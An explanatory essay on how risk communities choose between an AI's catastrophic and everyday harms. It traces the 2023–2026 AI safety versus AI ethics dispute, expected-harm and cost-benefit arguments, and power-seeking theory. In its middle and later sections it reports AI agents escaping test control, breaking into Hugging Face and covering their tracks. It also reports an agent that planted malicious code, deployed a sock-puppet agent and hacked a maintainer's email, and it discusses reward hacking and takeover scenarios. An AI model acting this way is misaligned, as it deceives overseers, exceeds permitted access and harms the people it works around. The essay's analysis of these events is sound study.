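# How risk communities choose between catastrophic and everyday harms of the same technology

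## What counts as a catastrophic harm, an everyday harm and a risk community

Many technologies cause both catastrophic and everyday harms. A nuclear reactor meltdown is rare but can force a whole region to evacuate, while the mines that supply reactor fuel expose workers to radon gas every year. A *risk community* consists of the researchers, officials, advocates and funders who study and publicise a technology's dangers. Its members have limited money, time and public attention, so they have to choose which kind of harm to emphasise, and they often accuse one another of choosing badly. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, belongs to one such community. A technology may have several risk communities, and they may not get along.

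*Catastrophic harm* is very large damage from one event or process. Almost anyone would include the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people, but authors disagree about where "very large" begins. A numerical threshold is of little use unless the author also specifies what it counts. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, put the line at roughly 10 per cent of the world's population, or some 800 million people today. They count people affected rather than people killed, so mass unemployment can qualify. They list the 1918 influenza as an example, but it would miss their threshold if only deaths counted, because it killed around 3 to 6 per cent of the people then alive.

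An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A totalitarian regime that nobody could remove would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people lived on under it. The Black Death killed a third of Europe but was not an existential catastrophe, because Europe recovered. Grey and Segerie add that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards.

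*Everyday harm* is damage that recurs in ordinary use or production and falls on identifiable people. Hiring software that marks down applicants from one ethnic group does everyday harm each time an employer runs it. The AI Incident Database, a public log of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, held more than 1,000 entries when Grey and Segerie wrote. "Everyday" describes only how the damage recurs, and an everyday harm can still be grave, as when a faulty system sends someone to jail.

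### Four contrasts that debaters run together

People tend to describe catastrophic harms as large, future, uncertain and global, and everyday harms as small, present, certain and local. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the AI version of this sorting as a caricature that nonetheless shapes public debate. Each of the four pairs marks a real distinction, but they vary independently, so inferring one from another will often lead to mistakes.

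A harm can be large or small in more than one sense. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, mostly one or two at a time, so the harm is small per event and enormous in total. Grey and Segerie reproduce a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that plots the scope of a harm, from a single person up to all future generations, against its severity, from imperceptible through endurable to "crushing". On this grid, a fatal crash is crushing and personal, while a slight loss of privacy for everyone who uses a search engine is global and barely noticeable. Calling one of them "larger" requires deciding how to weigh scope against severity, and debaters seldom make that decision openly.

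The contrast between future and present harms has held up worst in the AI debate, where writers long spoke of "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and that the difficulty of controlling AI systems could cause serious harm within a decade, if it has not already. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposed dropping the labels. He noted that as late as 2021, forecasts tended to put the critical breakthrough in AI decades away, but by 2024 many put it less than ten years away. Events since then have supported his point. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had escaped its control and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, recounts the later finding that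 some 1,200 agents had taken part, communicating through message boards they had built for themselves. Most stories of AI catastrophe depend on a loss of control, and this documented case killed nobody.

Both catastrophic and everyday harms can be uncertain. Historians have ample records of past pandemics, but nobody knows when the next one will come or how large it will be. Everyday harms can be hard to document. When a screening program rejects an applicant, the applicant usually gets no explanation and may not know that a program was involved, so an incident log will miss most such cases.

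Climate damage and reactor accidents show that the last pair, global and local, does not always line up with the others. Warming affects every country, and its heat waves, floods and crop losses have already begun. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) go further in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, writing that catastrophic climate change "has very likely already begun". Climate damage is therefore large, global, present and well documented, a combination that does not fit the usual sorting. It also does not strike at a single moment, unlike the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. The authorities moved more than 100,000 people out of the area around Chernobyl that year, and the worst contamination fell on parts of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. Most people would readily call Chernobyl a catastrophe, but it was regional and would not count as one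 under Grey and Segerie's 10 per cent threshold.

### Two technologies with equal expected deaths

Part of the difficulty survives even when everyone agrees on the numbers. *Expected harm* is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of its damage. Suppose that Technology A kills 1,000 people every year. Technology B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million. Expected deaths per year are then:

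- Technology A: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000
- Technology B: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

A planner who looked only at expected deaths would have no reason to prefer either.

The two technologies will nevertheless have very different records. If each year's risk is independent of the last, the chance that B goes *n* years without an accident is 0.999 to the power *n*, or 99 per cent over ten years, 96 per cent over a forty-year career and about 90 per cent over a century. Over ten years, A kills 10,000 people, while B almost certainly kills nobody but has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million or more.

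First, this makes A's death rate much easier to estimate than B's. If A's yearly toll varies as counts of independent accidents do, its standard deviation is about 32 deaths, so one year's figures are enough to estimate the rate to within a few per cent. A regulator who ordered a device that halved the deaths would see the result by the following year. For B, the yearly standard deviation is about 31,600 deaths, and nearly all of it comes from an event that has probably never happened.

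Suppose also that B's manufacturer insists the chance of an accident is only 1 in 10,000, and that an observer initially thinks the two figures equally likely. After ten years without an accident, the observer's confidence in the higher figure, 1 in 1,000, should fall from 50 per cent to 49.8 per cent. Ruling it out at the usual 5 per cent significance level would take almost 3,000 years without an accident. So people who think B is dangerous have to argue from engineering models, near misses and comparisons with other technologies, while the manufacturer can truthfully cite a record with no accidents. A regulator who cut the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would prevent as many expected deaths as the one who halved A's toll, but could not demonstrate the improvement from the accident record.

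A and B also differ in their victims and advocates. The people A kills can be identified, so their relatives can sue, their unions can campaign, and a local newspaper can print their photographs. B has no victims in ninety-nine decades out of a hundred, and nobody can know beforehand whether they would be one. Its critics will mostly be analysts, or engineers who have worked on it, speaking for people who have not asked them to. They can therefore be suspected of inventing the danger or having something to gain from it. Advocates for A's victims have a different problem, because the public has grown used to the deaths.

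Real disputes are harder than this one because nobody is given a probability like 1 in 1,000. Bristow and colleagues identify disagreement about the probability as one source of the AI dispute. One side expects that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, and the other thinks the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future.

### The dispute over AI, 2023 to 2026

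Those two sides are overlapping research communities called *AI safety* and *AI ethics*. AI safety focuses on loss of control and extreme misuse, and AI ethics on bias, labour, privacy and accountability. Häggström, a mathematician who places most of his own work on the safety side, thinks they differ mostly in emphasis, though he also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that the two "despise each other". Bristow and colleagues object to both names, arguing that concern for future generations is itself an ethical position and that biased policing is a safety issue for the people subjected to it. They also stress that many people fit neither camp.

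The dispute became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, that the harms of AI were "real and present" and resulted from the acts of people and corporations. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Lazar and colleagues replied the same day that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent.

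The journal *Nature* soon joined the critics with an editorial against talk of "AI doomsday". Price and Connelly (2023) replied in July, in *Nature and the Machines*, that such critics must weigh the consequences of being wrong. In August, Brauner and Chan (2023) urged people to discuss both sorts of harm in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, had said from the start that addressing present harms was crucial (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023), so the argument was over which harms should take priority.

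The dispute resumed in 2026. In May the linguist Emily Bender accused AI companies of using their warnings to draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labour, in remarks reprinted in the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). After the summer's break-ins, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic, and accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

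The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His estimate is a personal judgement. With about eight billion people alive, it means more than 800 million expected deaths, while a chance of one in a million means 8,000. People whose estimates differ that much are unlikely to agree on priorities, even if they share the same values.

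The replies came quickly. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote on 10 September that AI was already doing harm and that constant attention to the end of the world had made matters worse. On 14 September two magazines of the American left disagreed about the danger. In *The Intercept*, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk a convenient way for executives to avoid known harms, while Futrelle, in *The Nation*, argued that the rogue agents had made it untenable to dismiss the danger. On 1 October, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, one of the critics of March 2023, called claims of existential risk overblown and a cover for "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit.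 By then McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, was offering public-radio audiences a guide to a range of factions.

In 2023 Lazar and colleagues could assume that most signatories of the extinction statement thought runaway AI was "a way off yet". In 2026 Coxon was warning that some of the people building AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The complaint about distraction stayed much the same, but both sides could now make the argument from urgency that had supported it.

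### Where the views part

People who disagree about which harms to put first usually disagree about at least one of three questions.

The two kinds of harm can be compared by expected deaths, which are equal for A and B, or with F–N curves, which engineers use to plot the frequency of accidents against their death tolls. But if A's thousand victims always come from the same poor district, someone who gives priority to the worst off has a reason to deal with A first, and a count of expected deaths leaves that reason out. Bristow and colleagues find a split of this kind in AI, where the safety community's agenda expresses mainly utilitarian values (the interests of the greatest number, including future people) and the ethics community's agenda gives more weight to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

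The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that attention to catastrophic risk reduces the attention or resources given to everyday harms. Häggström explains why it could be true or false. If AI safety and AI ethics draw on a fixed pool of attention, whatever one gains the other loses. If alarm about safety instead makes people more interested in the effects of AI generally, some of that interest may spill over to ethics, perhaps enough to leave it better off. He had expected each camp to accuse the other of taking too much attention, but found that the demands to step back came overwhelmingly from the ethics side.

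Some measures might reduce both kinds of harm. An outside inspection before release, for example, might catch a system that discriminates as well as one that can break out of its test environment, but a rule on fair hiring does nothing about rogue agents. Bristow and colleagues report that the two AI communities support many of the same policies and blame many of the same causes, including competitive pressure and weak accountability. Lazar and colleagues are less hopeful about rules written with rogue AI in mind. They expect the regulations industry leaders have proposed to entrench those leaders' power, and so worsen the harms that people with AI are most likely to cause.

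## The case for putting catastrophe first

Most people who want catastrophe to come first accept that the everyday harms are real. They argue that the next hour of work or the next million dollars should go to preventing a disaster, and they usually give four reasons: the loss would be much larger, nobody could reverse it, existing institutions neglect the risk, and protection takes years to build. People made this case about nuclear war and engineered pandemics before they made it about AI.

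### The four claims

Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. With about 8 billion people alive today, an extinction risk of about 1 in 6,700 a year has the same expected death toll, and the forecasts that alarm AI researchers are far higher. Some advocates, called *longtermists*, are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. They also count the people who would never be born, and many of them think losing that future matters more than the deaths.

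The second claim is that society can learn from disasters it survives, whereas extinction would leave nobody to learn. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven, NASA redesigned the booster joint that had failed and flew again. Similarly, a fatal car crash is irreversible for the victim, but society can still build a safer car. How much people care about this difference seems to depend on what they are prompted to consider. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a survey that asked whether extinction is uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. Only 23 per cent thought so at first. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

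The argument that catastrophic risks are neglected rests on incentives. A manufacturer takes care partly because injured customers can sue or shop elsewhere, but both responses require that the victims or their relatives survive. At $13 million per death, a company worth $1 trillion could compensate about 77,000 families before it ran out of money. Further deaths would cost its shareholders nothing, so the threat of lawsuits gives them no more reason to prevent eight billion deaths than 77,000. Politicians and regulators have weak incentives too. Shulman and Thornley describe protection against global disaster as a collective action problem, in which anyone who contributes bears a large share of the costs and gets a small share of the benefit.

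When a risk is neglected, the first measures against it also tend to achieve more. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered germ has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10 per cent chance of then causing an existential catastrophe, so the combined risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratory research that halved the first figure would cut the combined risk by half a percentage point. A detection network that halved the second would then cut it by only a quarter of a point, though on its own it would have cut it by half a point. By the same reasoning, the case for putting catastrophe first weakens as spending on it grows. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk below $100 million a year, based on an estimate for 2020. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the Future of Life Institute alone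 has since received more than $600 million.

The last claim is that some protections work only if they exist before the disaster. Once a fast pandemic has spread, it is too late for a government to start work on a prototype vaccine or a network that checks wastewater for new germs. Technology B in the earlier example would probably never have an accident to prompt the spending, so somebody would have to start spending based on a forecast. With AI, nobody knows how long the necessary research will take.

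### Warnings from AI researchers in 2026

Several prominent AI researchers said in 2026 that the time for preparation was running out. Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September dispute, insisted in a post that AI developers sincerely feared human extinction this decade and that this was "not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that many executives soften their language for the press and express fear in private. Stanciuc stresses that Coxon called the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate to the pressure it operates under, rather than fake. Critics suspect that such warnings serve the industry, though Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

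Hubinger, who put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, gave a reason that amounts to the lead-time claim. He wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for the *alignment* of superintelligence, meaning a way to make systems far more capable than humans act as people intend, and is not clearly on track to find one. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent was a "not unreasonable estimate".

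Paul Christiano's warning carries some weight because he used to be more hopeful. He developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined OpenAI's board. According to Semafor, he had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and people would make it safe. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an "AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition: AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and a person would have as little hope of stopping them as a private citizen would have of stopping the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if nobody died, he says, a takeover would end human self-determination, and a permanent one would be an existential catastrophe.

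Christiano puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. His figure for the next year is about 10 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he also gave a 1 in 3 chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That last estimate is about a system's capability, not whether the system would use it. None of the three is directly comparable with Hubinger's estimate, which is about everyone dying.

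Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, recalls in an open letter to researchers he had trained that he neglected catastrophic risks because he told himself that they were remote, if real, and that others would find fixes in time (Bengio, 2026, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*). He now wants guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). In October he and Hinton joined 400 scientists in asking for an international regulator and public disclosure of AI breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

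### A cost-benefit argument about people alive today

Shulman and Thornley sympathise with longtermism but think it is a poor guide for a democratic government. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice now. A government acting on this view might pay researchers large salaries to abandon slightly dangerous technologies, staff sealed underground colonies, and cut Social Security to fund both. Voters would not accept this, so Shulman and Thornley ask how much a government should spend if only the present generation matters.

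They use the method by which US agencies already judge road-safety and pollution rules. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $13 million to save one expected life. Economists call that sum the *value of a statistical life*. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, so $13 million is a reasonable round number for today. Suppose that a policy cut the chance of death for each of 335 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points:

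- Expected lives saved: 335,000,000 × 0.001 = 335,000
- Value at $13 million a life: 335,000 × $13 million ≈ $4.4 trillion

Shulman and Thornley's own calculation is much more cautious. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, in a world of fewer than nine billion. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points cuts each American's chance of dying in one by about five-ninths of that, which saves 181,500 expected lives in a population of 330 million. At $7 million each, the bottom of the department's range, they are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and sees the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7 per cent a year leaves $646 billion, against a projected cost of less than $400 billion. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans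 already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even without counting the next generation.

The weakest figure in the calculation is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and to agree that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them this decade. They call that a low bar, but admit that they have no room for a full defence. On their cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, which leaves little margin. With the $11.8 million figure and a 3 per cent discount rate, the break-even point falls to 0.025 points, or 1 in 4,000. Their best guess is that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.5 points.

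Of the roughly $320 billion they itemise in their budget, about 94 per cent goes on defences against pandemics and up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance, so someone who has little confidence that AI is dangerous could still accept the whole calculation.

Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't make a programme the top priority. Spending $400 billion to save 181,500 lives works out at about $2.2 million a life. That is better value than many existing safety rules, as Shulman and Thornley say, but a road-safety scheme that saved lives at $1 million each would be better still. Their argument shows that governments should spend a lot more on reducing catastrophic risk, but it supports putting catastrophe ahead of everyday harms only where the everyday measures cost more per life saved.

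### How likely a disaster must be before it deserves attention

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) starts from a rule of ordinary safety work: the more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose fixing a fault uses resources that could have saved 1,000 lives elsewhere. If the fault could kill 100,000 people, the fix is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 100. If it could kill eight billion, the threshold drops to 1 in 8 million.

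Price thinks that those who dismiss a risk of extinction need to be far more certain than those who raise it, because a false reassurance would be the worse mistake. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many patients as possible heart-attack cases who turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack is worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. Price accuses *Nature*'s editors of dismissing the extinction risk without the expertise to be certain enough.

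Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even that would mean 800 expected deaths per "flight" if an accident killed everyone. He does not say whether a flight, for AI, would be one model, one year of development or the whole enterprise, and the standard means little until that is settled. His rule is mainly about what deserves serious assessment, and he wants a research community that studies short-term and long-term risks together.

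### Nobody has measured the probability

Sceptics object that these sums start from invented numbers. Hinton has put the risk of catastrophic harm at 20 per cent over 20 years but cautioned that such figures are "all just gut feelings", according to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. Even Axios, which urged its readers to take the September warnings seriously, called them impossible to validate. Surveys of experts collect more judgements of the same kind. Past alarms also give reason for doubt, and Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, lists overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug, runaway nanotechnology and fears that a particle collider would create a black hole.

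Price answers with the example of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had a large statistical trial to draw on. The fleet eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, so the engineers were close and the managers' figure was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. Price argues that decision-makers have to rely on such rough estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. He concedes that the shuttle engineers had designed the parts they were worried about, whereas AI researchers are forecasting the behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers who work at the same few companies may also share the same mistakes.

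Shulman and Thornley reply that their conclusions hold as long as the risk exceeds some low value, whatever the exact figure. For pandemics, their argument does not depend on forecasts of unprecedented events. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost.

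False alarms are evidence that people who warn of disaster are often wrong, and they should somewhat lower estimates of the risk. But afterwards, a false alarm is hard to tell from a disaster that people prevented, as with the Y2K bug, which programmers spent years fixing. Phillips adds that the wolf does eventually arrive in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

These replies work better for pandemics than for AI, which has had no event like COVID-19 from which to estimate a frequency. The researchers' estimates are good enough to justify studying the danger closely, but planners can't use them to distinguish a 2 per cent risk from a 50 per cent one, and decisions about costly measures may depend on that difference.

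### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If a large enough loss justifies action at any probability, anyone can justify any demand by describing a larger loss. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a million lives in return. You put the chance that this is true at one in a trillion and refuse. The stranger then raises the offer to a billion trillion lives, and a simple calculation of expected lives now favors handing over the wallet.

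Longtermist arithmetic can have the same problem. If the future could hold ten thousand trillion people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 expected lives, as many as Technology A kills in a decade. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the same cut would save less than a hundredth of one expected life. Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations, which limits the stakes and so removes much of the problem.

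Price grants that the objection is reasonable and says any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. But he thinks the objection doesn't apply to the AI debate, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny" (Hubinger's is 1 in 10).

That reply addresses the chance of disaster, but the chance that a given effort prevents the disaster may still be tiny. If $400 billion buys a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, then at the same rate $1 million buys a 1 in 400 million chance. A catastrophe here means at least five billion deaths, so the $1 million saves at least 12.5 lives in expectation, at no more than $80,000 each. Spending $1 million on road barriers might save fewer people in expectation but be far more likely to save somebody. Donors who care only about expected lives saved should fund the catastrophe work. Those who also want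 a fair chance of having made any difference have a reason to buy the barriers, even if the barriers save fewer lives in expectation.

### Whether AI systems would seek power

Many forecasts of AI catastrophe assume that advanced systems would try to take power from people. The usual argument for this is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek resources and try to stay switched on, because both are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that catastrophe follows. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument needs the much stronger premise that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering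 humanity.

One defence of that premise rests on examples of training that went wrong. In one, a program rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

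Another defence is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle in one of two positions. There are six ways to assign a high, a middling and a low reward to the three outcomes, and shutting down is best in only two of them. With 99 positions in the room, shutting down would be best in only one in a hundred of the possible assignments. In this sense, staying switched on is best under "most" sets of rewards.

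Thorstad objects that counting possible rewards reveals little about which ones training would produce. There are many ways to harm an old lady at a crossing and few ways to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person more likely to attack her. He also imagines adding to the agent's environment a large region called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. By the theorem's counting, most agents would tend to go there, and engineers would have an easy fix. But if a clever agent would see that all of Dreamland is much the same as being switched off, the number of positions is not a good guide to its behaviour.

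Defenders of the catastrophe case can reply, as Price does, that failing to prove AI dangerous does not prove it safe. Thorstad thinks that the unprecedented level of policy interest in existential risk requires an argument strong enough to match. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Price requires stronger arguments for more burdensome responses. Weak arguments may be enough to justify research and testing, but a long halt to AI development would need much stronger ones.

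The behaviour of recent systems more directly weakens the inference from what GPT-4o said about tumours, since a model can give the right moral answer in conversation and act badly on a task. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's description of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent covered its tracks, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the code, and hacked the maintainer's email. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year".

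The agent in that test was still cheating to complete an assignment, which is far from seeking control over humanity. Christiano and Hinton trace the danger to how companies train particular systems, rewarding a high score rather than real help. Their claim does not depend on a theorem about intelligent agents in general. Thorstad says the argument needs assumptions of this sort, about a system's design, capacity to learn and training. Nobody yet knows whether such cheating would grow into a pursuit of power as systems become more capable.

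## The case for putting present harms first

People who want to put present harms first argue from damage that has already happened. Investigators can document it, reporters can name the victims, and an engineer or a court can try a remedy and see whether it works. The people harmed seldom decide which risks governments discuss. Many critics of the AI industry add that talk of extinction serves the companies that build the technology.

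### Harms with victims and dates

In October 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those it selected, and would have made up 46.5 per cent if it had treated equally ill people alike. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

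Gebru's best-known research is another example. In February 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's program misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none of the three misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Within a year, IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had halved and Microsoft's had dropped from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent. Police use related software to identify suspects. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family for a theft he had not committed, because a program had matched his driving licence photograph to blurry shop footage. The city settled his lawsuit in June 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone on a face-recognition match alone.

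The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to decide which childcare benefit claims to check for fraud, and it gave applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and ordered many of them to repay years of benefit. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The program was only part of the cause, because under the rules at the time a family could lose its whole benefit for the year over a missing signature.

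Microsoft's fix was shown to work within a year, which would not be possible for a safety measure for Technology B because its accidents are very rare. But the three cases don't establish how these harms rank against others. Nobody has a total for the damage AI does in a year, so nobody can say what preventing a tenth of it would be worth. People who give priority to the worst off may not need a total. The documentation also lags behind the technology. All three systems were far simpler than today's AI agents, and outsiders often need years to get the data.

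Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, describes two events that bear on who sets the agenda. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Six days later, President Trump and a group of executives that included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei met at the White House and signed voluntary safety standards that set limits on the executives' own companies.

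### What the critics think of extinction

Critics who put present harms first disagree about whether the fear of extinction is justified. Gebru, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think it is unfounded. Gebru told Democracy Now! that company heads market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". According to Phillips' summary, Bender and Hanna's 2025 book *The AI Con* describes AI as elaborate autocomplete, or a "stochastic parrot" that pieces together patterns of words without understanding them.

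Bender and Hanna have not softened their criticism since. Their newsletter accused Senator Bernie Sanders of giving a platform to "boosterism" (Muldowney (2025), in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*). When he later held a panel on the existential threat of AI, their podcast notes called it the latest stop on his "descent into doomerism" (Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*). On this view, people who warn about superintelligence make the same false claim as people who advertise it.

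The socialist writer Richard Seymour defends a similar position in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He thinks a language model has no more of an inner goal than a thermostat does, though researchers may describe it as having goals because this helps them predict what it does. In his view, stories of rogue AI rest on mistaking that convenient description for a real cause that can generate further goals, such as self-preservation.

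Much of the danger from AI does not depend on whether it wants or understands anything. A computer virus does neither, and it can still shut down a hospital. Phillips recounts that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had explicit instructions to stay off the web and tried to cover their tracks. If treating such systems as though they had goals correctly predicts what they will do next, the people who have to contain them need that prediction, whether or not the goals are real. The break-in also makes "elaborate autocomplete" a poor guide to what AI can do, but it does not show that AI could or would kill everyone, which is the claim these critics reject most firmly.

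*Nature*'s editorial of June 2023 argues mainly from the effects of doomsday talk. According to the passages in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the editors objected that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation, and that such talk lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion. They quoted Amba Kak, the institute's director, who said that open letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The editorial closed by calling for "serious discussion about actual risks", in a passage that Price and Connelly quote. That wording presupposes that extinction is not an actual risk, and neither objection is evidence for that.

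*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine *Noema*, questions how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Written after the extinction statement of May 2023, it argues that one species drives another extinct by competing for its resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and that AI acting alone can do none of these. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so the essay reasons that a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive. To manage without them, it would need a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories, and every step towards one would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

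This dependence on human labour is a good reason to doubt that AI could kill everybody soon. It offers less protection against the takeover that Christiano fears, since a system that needed human labour could seize control and keep people working. Checkpoints also help only if people stop at them, and competing companies may find each further step of automation profitable.

Richards and colleagues compare rogue AI to an asteroid strike, a risk on which societies sensibly spend little. An asteroid large enough to cause a mass extinction hits Earth roughly once every 100 million years, a chance of about 1 in 10 million per decade. If AI were that safe, present harms would easily come first. But Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI is a million times higher, so the comparison assumes that the risk is low, which is the point in dispute.

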